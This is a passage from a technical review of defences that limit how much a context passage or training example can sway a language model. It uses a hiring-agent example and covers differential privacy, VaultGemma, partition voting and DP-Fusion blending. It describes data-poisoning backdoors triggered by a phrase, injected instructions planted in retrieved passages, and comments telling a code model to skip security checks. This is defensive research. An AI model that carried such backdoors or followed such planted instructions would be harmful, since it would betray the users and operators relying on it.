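The proof assumes that a safe string gives the adversary no information. This can fail in practice if the program censors only suspicious questions, because an empty reply then reveals that the question looked suspicious. The proof also assumes that the developer knows L, which requires finding the worst case over every possible question and every set of beliefs an adversary might start with.

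The cap also holds only on average. When t is 25%, one adversary in four receives the full reply. If each attempt gets a fresh random draw, an adversary who asks the same question ten times has a 94% chance of receiving it at least once. For k questions, the paper proves a bound of kc plus a term for dependence between the replies, so keeping the total fixed requires a much smaller t for each question.

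A second theorem covers every mechanism that meets the criterion. It bounds the information an honest user can gain by the sum of three quantities:

- the cap c;
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain if the user knew the answer to the harmful one;
- the information that the reply gives about harmless answers to the harmful question.

If the two questions are the same, the second quantity is zero, and the user can learn at most c nats about the harmful answers. If they are unrelated, the second quantity is large and the theorem hardly restricts the user.

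Under these results, the loss of usefulness can be small or zero, although the abstract describes it as inevitable. Censorship causes no loss when L is already below c, and the general bound has little effect when honest questions don't overlap with harmful ones. In that case, randomised response gives up usefulness unnecessarily, because it sets t by the worst question and so also suppresses 75% of the replies about parking.

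### A claimed ceiling for code models

Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, presents a combined limit on capability and a quantity labelled security for models that write programs. An attacker turns a prompt p into an altered prompt p̃, for example by renaming variables or adding a comment that tells the model to skip security checks. The theorem states that

Cap + Sec ≤ H(c*) + I(p; p̃)

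Cap is the mutual information between the reference solution c* and the program the model writes from p. Sec is the mutual information between the programs the model writes from p and from p̃. The right side contains the entropy of the reference solution and the mutual information between the two prompts.

The theorem assumes that the prompt determines the reference solution and that the attacker cannot see the model's random draws. It also assumes that the model writes the two programs independently, with no memory, shared cache or tool state connecting them. The theorem therefore suits an offline benchmark but doesn't apply to most agents.

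The proof of the inequality bounds capability and security separately, with Cap ≤ H(c*) and Sec ≤ I(p; p̃), and then adds the two bounds. Raising Cap to its maximum doesn't lower the maximum for Sec, so the inequality doesn't imply a tradeoff between them.

The name Sec is also misleading. Tai explains that Sec measures how much the two outputs have in common, not whether an exploit succeeds. A model that ignored the attacker's changes and wrote the same correct program from both prompts could have a high Sec, even though a defender would want the model to behave this way.

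Another theorem in the paper says more about the cost of a defence. Let h be a filter that rewrites prompts before the model sees them, and let C be the task. Then

I(h(p); h(p̃)) ≥ H(C) − H(C | h(p)) − H(C | h(p̃))

The two subtracted terms measure how much uncertainty about the task remains after reading each filtered prompt. If there are 16 equally likely tasks and both filtered prompts identify the task perfectly, the prompts must share at least four bits of information. A filter cannot remove all of it without also removing information about the task.

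Tai calculates this floor for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, by grouping the problems according to the type and sign of the example outputs in each prompt. This gives 34 classes with an entropy of 2.19 nats. If a filter lets a reader recover the class from either prompt with at most 10% error, Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a bound on the remaining uncertainty, gives a floor of 0.84 nats.

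This floor may consist entirely of harmless information about the task. To separate the task from the attack, Tai trained a classifier to recognise the type of alteration from the difference between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. On CodeLlama-7B it was 79% accurate, compared with 25% by chance. Removing comments from the prompts cut this signal by about half with little loss in performance, because the comments contained much of the attack but little information about the task. The model still solved 36% of the problems. By contrast, keeping only the function's signature (its name and inputs) lowered the share of problems a Qwen2.5-Coder model solved from 84% to 31%.

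### Informing an ally without informing an observer

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) uses a test adapted from a party game to measure how well models serve two readers with a single message. The model sees a category, up to 12 words from it and one secret word, and writes a hint of at most five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick out the hint from among five decoys written without knowledge of the secret. An observer who sees the hint and the word list must guess the secret. For the secret word "hat", the hint "rabbit" works well because the ally sees the connection to a magician's hat, while the observer may not.

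Three language models played both the ally and the observer. Utility is the probability that the ally assigns to the right hint, and leakage is the probability that the observer assigns to the secret word. Avsian and Heck rescaled both so that chance is 0 and certainty is 100. Each hint's score is its utility multiplied by the share that did not leak, and the table shows averages.

| Source of the hint | Utility | Leakage | Score |
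|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B, writing a second hint from its first | 63.3 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| A synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |

The models' more useful hints usually leaked more. A bare synonym for the category, which reveals almost nothing about the secret, scored higher than most of the models. People matched Gemma's utility with far less leakage, so the models' results are not the best possible.

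The comparison favours people, however. Their figures use the best of three hints for each of 117 secrets, while the models wrote one hint for each of 1,394 secrets. People were also told to make the secret hard for an outsider to guess, while the models were told to "strongly hint" at it. The abstract reports human scores up to four times as high as the models' scores, but they were 1.7 times as high as those for Gemma's first hints. The leakage figures are less certain than the utility figures, because the simulated observers matched the most common human guess on only 67% of items, while the simulated allies matched it on 89%.

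### When utility and leakage move separately

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to negotiate and fill in applications for a user without giving away facts the other side could exploit. Each case contains one to five facts the task needs and two to five private facts, such as a tenant's maximum budget. After the agent replies, a second model that has not seen the private facts tries to reconstruct them from the conversation. A judge model then scores the reply's utility, U, and its leakage, L. Leakage is the share of private facts recovered, weighted by how harmful disclosing each one would be. Training rewards U − 0.5L.

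The table gives averages in percent before and after training. The last row shows Huang and colleagues' reproduction of an earlier method, in which the model learns to imitate another model's word probabilities.

| Model and training | Utility | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 → 62.8 | 37.0 → 5.6 |
| Marin-8B | 51.5 → 62.5 | 56.6 → 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.5 → 59.5 | 57.7 → 19.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, earlier method | 52.5 → 38.7 | 57.7 → 29.2 |

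The new training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 points, and utility rose. Within each model's replies, utility and leakage had a correlation close to zero, and the most useful replies ranged from no leakage to complete leakage. The remaining leaks often occurred when agents added a supporting fact nobody had requested. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies and were about as common before training as after, so the agents did not protect secrets by lying more.

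The benchmark's design makes this result likely. Huang and colleagues generated the necessary facts first and then excluded any private fact that repeated, refined or followed from them. The task therefore required no private facts, so in principle an agent could leak nothing without losing utility. A poor way of reducing leakage can still lower utility, as the earlier method did by almost 14 points. Training on story-writing also reduced leakage, partly by making replies less informative.

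These scores are not formal limits, because a better opponent than those tested might recover more. When a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the opponent, Llama-3.1-8B kept 82.5% of its reduction in leakage and Qwen3-4B kept 86.5%.

### Setting the limit

The employer should first list what each output needs from the protected part. The team assignment needs the CV and has 16 possible answers. The salary field and the list of e-mail recipients need nothing from it.

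Next comes the ceiling. If the employer wants an accuracy of A, the formulas above give the loosest limits that rule it out, and any workable limit must be at least

ε ≥ ln [(N − 1)A / (1 − A)] or b ≥ log₂(NA)

For 90% accuracy across 16 teams, the limit must be at least 4.9 for ε, 3.85 bits for leakage, or 0.89 for total variation, depending on which measure is used. These values assume an ideal mechanism, and a real one may need higher limits.

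The employer then compares these values with the harm it can tolerate. An ε of 4.9 would let an injected line raise a team's chance from 10% to more than 99%, which is almost no protection. If the employer instead requires that rewriting a CV never change any team's chance by more than 10 percentage points, no mechanism can be more than 16% accurate.

The employer can accept lower accuracy, tolerate more influence or change the task. It could change the task, for example, by giving applicants a supervised skills test and treating the result as unprotected context. If the test alone identifies the right team 85% of the time, the employer can cut the CV's influence on the assignment to zero and lose at most 15 percentage points of accuracy. For the salary field and the e-mail recipients, it can set the limit at zero from the start, because the CV contains no information needed for either.

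## Limiting the influence of one training example

Limits on the context do not cover what a model learned during training. Suppose the employer fine-tunes the hiring agent's model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset of 20,000 past applications and the recruiters' decisions. One application may contain a salary that the model should never repeat, or text planted to sway later decisions. That application's effect is spread across the finished model, so the employer cannot simply remove it afterwards and has to limit it during training.

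### One update of DP-SGD

A training program computes a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter. The program then moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the error. Nothing caps the size of one example's gradient, so one unusual example can dominate the step.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) caps each example's contribution and adds noise to hide what remains. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, describe the standard method before modifying it. With random batches, one update goes as follows:

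1. Put each example into the batch with a fixed probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a cap C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size B, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters.

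Suppose a model has two parameters, and B = 4, C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1. The batch contains three honest applications and a planted one.

| Application | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Second | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Third | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Planted | (60, 80) | 100 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 1.2), so before noise is added, the update changes the parameters by (−0.0225, −0.03). Without the planted application, the change would be (−0.0075, −0.01). The two changes are 0.025 apart. This distance equals ηC/B, the most that adding or removing any one example can move this update. Without clipping, the planted application would have moved the parameters by 2.5, a hundred times as far.

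The noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of ησC/B, which is also 0.025 here, so it obscures the effects of the planted application and the honest ones equally. Clipping has also already halved the third application's influence. Private training uses very large batches because they reduce the noise in the average.

### From one update to a training run

The cap of 0.025 applies to one update. An example that shifts the parameters early also changes the later gradients of every other example, so its effect on the finished model may be larger. The privacy accounting allows for this because the guarantee for each update holds whatever parameters the update starts from.

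If an update uses an example, the Rényi divergence at order α between the results with and without that example is at most α/(2σ²), and these bounds add up across updates. Suppose the employer runs 100 updates with σ = 50, and every update uses every application. The total is 100α/5,000, or 0.02α. At α = 25 this comes to 0.5, and converting it with δ = 0.00001 adds 0.48, so ε = 0.98. The accounting program tries many values of α and keeps the smallest ε.

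Random batches allow the same guarantee with much less noise, because any one example misses most updates and an observer doesn't know which ones included it. Google used this effect to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a σ of only 0.614, which would give weak protection in an update known to include a given example. But the training data held about 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, and an average batch contained 517,989 sequences. Each sequence therefore had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch and took part in about four of the 100,000 updates.

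The proof behind a claimed ε applies only if the program samples training data the way the proof assumes, so the sampling is worth checking when judging the claim. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the team first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise.

### The cost in capability

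VaultGemma's guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. Long documents also fill several sequences, so the guarantee does not cover a whole document or a person.

The next table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without DP, on some of the benchmarks that Google lists for it. Scores are in percent.

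| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google concludes that privately trained models are now about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its private model, VaultGemma, trails a newer ordinary model most at recalling facts, by 28.5 points. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

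*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. Each model was given the titles of encyclopedia articles and wrote the text, and a program checked every claim against the real article. On AI topics, the real articles supported 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims and 49.4% of Gemma 2's. On science topics, they supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1% on the science topics, although its training data predated those articles.

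An employer is more likely to fine-tune a model privately than to train one from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 mostly random articles, including 124 on recent AI topics. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of the model's claims about those topics that were supported from 32.9% to 37.7%. After private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, so the model learned little or nothing measurable about the topics. Private fine-tuning also leaves the data from the original training unprotected.

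The guarantee entails some loss of factual recall. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many. The number of sequences needed depends on the size of the training run. When Ramesh and colleagues trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even with that much repetition.

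VaultGemma was the largest open model of its kind when Google released it. Earlier privately trained models had hundreds of millions of parameters, according to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). No privately trained model larger than VaultGemma seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Concentrating on sensitive tokens

Most words in a job application are not secret, so protecting them all equally seems wasteful. Yu and colleagues try to concentrate the protection on sensitive tokens, such as names, dates and places, which a detector marks first. In its broadest setting, the detector also marks pronouns, verbs, and the subjects and objects of sentences. The training program then multiplies the gradients of most unmarked tokens by a small weight, typically about 0.2, before clipping the whole record's gradient and adding noise.

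The noise still covers the whole record's gradient, as in ordinary DP-SGD. Reweighting changes only how much of that gradient comes from the marked tokens. Updates that use reweighting therefore keep the same record-level guarantee, even when the detector makes mistakes.

The savings come from running very few of these updates. In the fastest version, the model first trains without DP on text that a program has stripped of the marked tokens, then trains briefly with DP on the full text. Yu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters by planting a six-digit number in the data. They measured the number's exposure, which reaches 19.9 bits when the model ranks the right number above all other candidates.

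| Training | Relative computing time | Perplexity (lower is better) | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD throughout | 40 | 27.05 | 1.36 |
| Marked tokens removed, then a short private stage | 2.6 | 22.60 | 2.21 |

The faster version no longer provides a guarantee for the whole record. Its first stage neither clips gradients nor adds noise, so the words left in the text can influence the model without limit, and noise added later cannot formally undo this. The paper lists an ε below 2.58 for the combination, but this figure can apply only to the private stage. A guarantee for the full run would have to define adjacency by the marked tokens alone, and would not cover any secret the detector missed. The exposure figures for the private stage rest on the assumption that the detector found every secret.

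This approach is even less suitable for protecting integrity, because planted text does not have to contain a name or a date and so can pass through the first stage with its full influence.

### Many poisoned examples

DP-SGD limits the influence of each training example, but an attacker can plant many. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

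The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

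Group privacy extends a DP guarantee to such an attack by multiplying ε by the number of examples changed. When δ = 0, changing k examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). With ε = 2 and k = 250, the factor is e^500, a number with 218 digits, so the guarantee provides no useful limit on the influence of 250 examples. Suppose the finished model would have a one-in-a-million chance of containing a certain backdoor without the attack. With ε still at 2, the upper limit on that chance is 2.2% for five poisoned examples and 16% for six, and it exceeds 100% for seven. To keep the factor for 250 examples no higher than e, the employer would need an ε of at most 0.004 per example.

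A positive δ makes the limit weaker still. Each further change multiplies the slack from the earlier ones by e^ε and adds another δ, so for any set S of finished models,

P(S after k changes) ≤ e^(kε) P(S before) + δ (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With VaultGemma's values, the last term is 0.8% for ten sequences and 46% for twelve. For thirteen it exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer limits the probability of any outcome, even one that was impossible before. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, and a document of that length spans at least two VaultGemma sequences. Under this guarantee, 250 such documents would count as at least 500 changes.

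The formula uses only ε and δ, and someone who also knows the training settings can calculate a somewhat better guarantee. In the earlier example with σ = 50 and 100 updates, ten applications together can shift each sum of gradients by 10C, which makes the divergence 100 times as large. Converting that divergence directly gives ε = 11.6 with δ still at 0.00001, while the general formula gives ε = 9.8 but a δ of 0.11. For 250 applications, direct conversion gives an ε above 1,000, which is as useless as the general formula's result.

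The bound at ε = 2 is too weak to rule out the attack, but the attack might still fail against a model trained with DP. Clipping and noise might weaken a backdoor as they weaken a model's memory of facts. Souly and colleagues trained their models without DP, so this would need to be tested.

### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate shards, trains one classifier on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A hash function, which turns an example's content into a number, determines its shard. Each example an attacker adds or removes therefore changes only one shard, and so at most one vote.

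Suppose 100 models vote on a CV, and 71 choose REJECT and 29 choose ADVANCE. A poisoned example can at worst turn one REJECT into an ADVANCE, which cuts the margin of 42 by two. After 21 such switches the vote is tied at 50 each. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the decision is certain to survive

ρ = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

additions or removals, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several possible answers, the smallest ρ over all the winner's rivals applies. Here ρ is 21 if ties go to REJECT and 20 if they go to ADVANCE. Editing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

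This certificate applies to only one CV. If the next CV splits the models 51 to 49, a single example may be enough to reverse the decision. The certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). It does not protect confidentiality, because an example can still have unlimited influence on the model trained on its shard.

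The proof requires that nothing else connect the shards. Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed so that each shard always produces the same model. They also corrected existing code that scaled the images in each shard with constants calculated from the whole training set. Starting every model from the same pretrained model is safe only if the attacker could not poison the pretrained model's training data.

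Using more shards produces more votes, but each model trains on less data. The last column below shows how many training examples could be added or removed with the vote still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
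| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On the harder photographs, five times as many models made both the accuracy and the certificate worse.

A certificate against 250 poisoned documents needs at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, following a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million for each. By the same rule, that is enough for only 26 million parameters, about a fifth of the size of the smallest GPT-2. Training the models would take little computing power, but they would be very weak, and the system would have to run all 500 for every decision.

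Better ways of dividing the data may not help much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several models in a planned pattern. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a correct prediction needs at least n clean examples, no method can withstand more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If so, voting over shards is within a constant factor of the best possible method, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

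Trusted pretraining lowers n. Levine and Feizi also studied attackers who can change only the labels. In that case, all the models can safely share image features learned from the unlabelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 models trained on about 50 labels each, a single model was 75.8% accurate and the vote was 89.0% accurate. On at least half of the test images, the vote withstood 392 changed labels. The employer could also start from a model it trusts and fine-tune 100 copies on 200 past applications each. Its certificates could then cover at most 50 added applications, and they would not cover poison in the original model.

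## Limiting a passage's influence by blending output distributions

Private training does not limit the influence of text that enters the context later, such as the CV the hiring agent is reading or the salary ceiling in its instructions. The simplest way to limit that influence is to leave the passage out, but then its useful information is lost too. Blending is a compromise in which a program runs the model twice at every step, once with the passage and once without it, and draws the next token from a mixture of the two next-token distributions. The program gives the distribution with the passage as much weight as it can while keeping the mixture's difference from the other distribution within a set limit.

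The method was first used to protect training data. In *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) fine-tuned several models on separate parts of a private dataset and blended each model's predictions with those of a public model. An earlier method had blended predictions with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and it needed an ε of about 60 to be practical. Blending with a public model works better because its predictions are already fluent. *DP-Fusion* applies the same technique to passages in the context, using predictions from a run without the passage in place of the public model's.

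### Finding the largest weight

For one protected passage, each token takes four steps:

1. Replace the passage with placeholders of the same length, so that its length reveals nothing, and run the model to get a distribution q.
2. Run the model with the passage in place to get a distribution p.
3. Find the largest weight λ between 0 and 1 for which the blend λp + (1 − λ)q stays within a set Rényi divergence of q, measured in both directions.
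4. Draw a token from the blend, append it to the output and start again. Both runs now read the new token.

Step 3 uses bisection, which works because the divergence never falls as λ rises. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 10% without the passage and 80% with it, "no" has the remaining probability, and the limit is 0.1 at order 2. The program first tries λ = 0.5, which gives "yes" a probability of 45% and a divergence of 0.86. This is over the limit, so the program tries 0.25, where the divergence is still too high at 0.29, and then 0.125, where it is 0.08. The answer lies between 0.125 and 0.25. After 14 halvings, the remaining range for the weight is less than 0.0001 wide, and the program uses its lower end so that the blend never exceeds the limit.

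For two outcomes at order 2, the divergence is ln[1 + (x − 0.1)²/0.09], where x is the blended chance of "yes", so the result can also be worked out by hand.

| Divergence limit per token | Largest weight λ | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 49% |
| 1.87 or more | 1 | 80% |

With a limit of 0.1, no passage can raise the probability of this "yes" above 20%. If the token is the hiring agent's whole decision, this gives the employer a clear and useful guarantee. When the passage hardly changes the next token, λ is 1 and the limit doesn't alter the output.

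*DP-Fusion* can also set separate limits for several groups of tokens, such as one for names and another for dates. It runs the model once for each group, with only that group visible, then averages the blends, which dilutes each group's influence. If only one of eight groups pushes the model towards "yes" and the limit is 0.1, the average probability of "yes" is 11%. With no limit, it would still be only 19%.

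### The guarantee for a whole text

A limit on one token says little about a long text, because the divergences add up. For T tokens and m groups, *DP-Fusion* gives each group a guarantee of

ε = T/(α − 1) × ln[(m − 1)/m + e^(4β(α − 1))/m] + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

Here α is the order and αβ is the limit per token, so at order 2, a limit of 0.01 means β = 0.005. The logarithm is small when m is large because each group affects only one of the m blends in the average.

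The court-document experiment described below used texts of up to 900 tokens, eight groups and a δ of 0.001. At a limit of 0.01, the bracket equals 1.0025, its logarithm is 0.0025, and 900 tokens contribute 2.3. The last term adds 6.9, so ε is 9.2. At a limit of 0.1, the tokens contribute 24.6 and ε is 31.5. The 6.9 comes from δ and would remain even if the passage had no influence. A higher order would shrink it, but the limit would then have to hold at that order.

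These figures don't match the paper's, which reports an average ε from 16 to 66 over the same range of limits. A missing factor of α may explain part of the difference. The formula relies on a proof by Flemings and colleagues that bounds the divergence between two blends by 4αβ, but it uses 4β instead. Restoring the α gives 11.5 and 60.6, which are closer to the reported values.

The correct figure also depends on the adjacency rule. If the rule replaces the passage with a blank, the factor of four is unnecessary, because the program has already checked each blend against the run with the blank. A direct calculation then gives an ε of 8.0 at the stricter limit and 18.7 at the looser one, so the printed formula is conservative.

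The effect of swapping one passage for another is harder to bound. The step to 4αβ is valid if the limit holds at every order, but the program enforces it at only one. Suppose a token has a chance of one in a million without the passage. A limit of 0.01 at order 2 lets one passage raise that chance to one in 10,000 and another lower it to one in ten billion. The divergence between those two blends is about 4.6, not 0.04. The formula therefore doesn't provide a guarantee for swaps, with or without the extra α.

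Even the most favourable of these values give only weak guarantees. With an ε of 9.2, an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance without the protected group could have a 97% chance with it. An attacker who has to pick the right secret from five candidates could succeed more than 99.9% of the time without violating the guarantee.

### Court documents and medical records

The measured results look much better than the bound. The researchers used Qwen 2.5, a model with seven billion parameters, to paraphrase 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators had marked eight kinds of private detail, which made up 16% of the characters. The attacker knew the model's weights and the rest of the document, and had to pick the missing details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

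The attacker's success rate was 26% at a limit of 0.01 and 29% at a limit of 0.1. It was 28% with plain redaction, in which the model paraphrased a document with the private details removed, and 63% when the model paraphrased the original document.

The paraphrases were also barely more useful than redacted ones. The researchers measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token of the original document with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. It was 1.03 with the full document, 1.46 with redaction, and between 1.43 and 1.46 with blending. A second model, asked which paraphrase kept more of the original information, chose the blended one over the redacted one 45% of the time at the strictest limit and 56% at the loosest. The sixfold lower perplexity claimed in the abstract is relative to an older private method whose output was often gibberish.

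A strict limit keeps every blend close to the run without the private details, so the text is nearly what redaction would have produced. This explains both the good privacy and the small gain.

The researchers also tested the effect of loosening the limit. They took 100 excerpts from the court cases, wrote a four-option multiple-choice question about a detail in each, and had the model answer from a privatised version. They treated all private details as a single group. The attack figures come from paraphrases of the full documents.

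| Version | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 63% |
| Redacted | 34% | 28% |
| Blended, limit of 0.1 | 38% | 29% |
| Blended, limit of 5 | 60% | 46% |
| Blended, limit of 10 | 85% | 56% |

Blending recovers most of the lost accuracy only when the limit is loose enough for the attacker to recover most of the secrets. This is consistent with the accuracy ceilings described earlier, since many of the questions ask about the details that the limit protects. At such loose limits, the formal guarantee no longer offers meaningful protection. With one group, a per-token limit of 5 allows a total divergence of 1,000 over 200 tokens.

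*DP-Fusion* attributes the small gain over redaction to the low share of private text in the court cases. In a second dataset of 181 medical reports, 56% of the characters counted as private, and redaction removed most of the content. The paraphrases' similarity to the original (where 1 means identical) rose from 0.50 with redaction to 0.63 at a limit of 5 and 0.83 at a limit of 10, compared with 0.84 for the original document. On average, the attacks succeeded 12% of the time at a limit of 5, the same as with redaction, and 17% at a limit of 10, compared with 69% for the original.

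This is the best evidence for blending, but the attacks were weak. With five candidates, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time, so these attacks did worse than chance on every version except the original. A better attack might recover considerably more.

### The prompt-injection test

To test blending against prompt injection, the researchers took 100 questions, each with several retrieved passages, and planted in one passage an instruction to begin the answer with a fixed string such as "HELLO 3000". They tried ten strings with each question, for a total of 1,000 prompts, and counted an attack as successful if the exact string appeared anywhere in the output.

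Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 51% of the time on average. Only one of the ten strings reached 90%, and the weakest succeeded 3% of the time, although the paper's text mentions a success rate of at least 90%. With blending, the rate was 0% at limits of 0.001, 0.01 and 1.0, 0.2% at a limit of 5, and 13% at a limit of 10. The defence had no effect at a limit of 100.

The paper calls the result at the three strict limits "perfect security", which overstates the result. The attacker didn't adapt to the defence, and the strings were easy to block because the model would almost never write them unprompted. If a token has a one-in-a-million chance without the passage, a limit of 1.0 at order 2 caps its probability with the passage at 0.13%, a limit of 5 at 1.2% and a limit of 10 at 15%. A string of several such tokens is even harder to produce.

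An adaptive attacker would aim for an output that is already plausible. The hiring agent is expected to write either ADVANCE or REJECT. A limit of 1.0 stopped all 1,000 attacks, but that limit would still let an injected sentence raise the chance of ADVANCE from 10% to 49%.

Even a limit of 0.01 lets the one-in-a-million token become 100 times as likely. If that token starts a tool call that sends files to an outside address, the employer should cap that ratio directly or block the call in ordinary code.

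The test also gave the defence an advantage because the researchers knew which passage contained the attack and blended the model's output distribution with one from a run without that passage. They could have stopped the attacks just as well by deleting the passage. In practice, the system would have to treat each retrieved passage as a separate group, which would dilute the influence of the harmless passages along with the malicious one. The experiment didn't measure how well the model answered the questions, so it doesn't show whether blending keeps more of a passage's usefulness than deletion does.

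### Missed details and linked groups

The guarantee covers only the tokens that someone has marked. In the court cases, people marked them by hand. On 690 mentions of names in the same documents, the best automatic tagger tested missed 3.9% and the worst missed 19.4%. Documents contained about seven mentions on average, so if the misses were independent, even the best tagger would leave at least one name exposed in about a quarter of the documents.

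The best tagger did worse on other details, such as identification numbers. When it did all the marking, the average success of the attacks rose to 38% with blending at a limit of 0.01 and to 51% with plain redaction. Neither method formally protects a detail that the tagger misses. Marking too much is safer, because it reduces usefulness somewhat but keeps the guarantee.

Correlated text is a problem even when all of it is marked, because *DP-Fusion* assumes that revealing one group tells an observer nothing about another. If one group contains a candidate's name and another contains an e-mail address built from it, both can push the output towards that name, so the name's total influence may exceed the limit on either group. The employer can avoid this by putting all text that shares a secret or an author into one group, but must know about the link to do so.

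Blending also needs more computing power, because with m groups the program runs the model m + 1 times for every token. One group needs two runs, and eight groups need nine. The runs can happen in parallel, which keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the total computation. The program also needs the full next-token distribution from each run, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Clipping the logits

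A program can limit the logits instead of the probabilities they produce. It then relies on the exponential mechanism, a standard differential privacy method that scores each option and picks it with probability proportional to e^(score/τ). A lower temperature τ favours high scores more strongly. Ordinary sampling from a language model already has this form, with the logits as scores.

Suppose that changing the protected part can move each logit by at most s. The numerator of a token's softmax probability then changes by a factor of at most e^(s/τ), and so does the denominator. The probability itself changes by a factor of at most e^(2s/τ), so each token satisfies DP with

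ε = 2s/τ and δ = 0

A language model on its own has no useful cap on s. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, impose one by clipping. Their program writes synthetic text that resembles a batch of B private documents, and it produces each token as follows:

1. Run the model once without any private document to get the public logits.
2. Run it once with each of the B documents and subtract the public logits from the results.
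3. Clip every difference to the range from −C to C.
4. Average the clipped differences over the documents, add the average to the public logits and sample at temperature τ.

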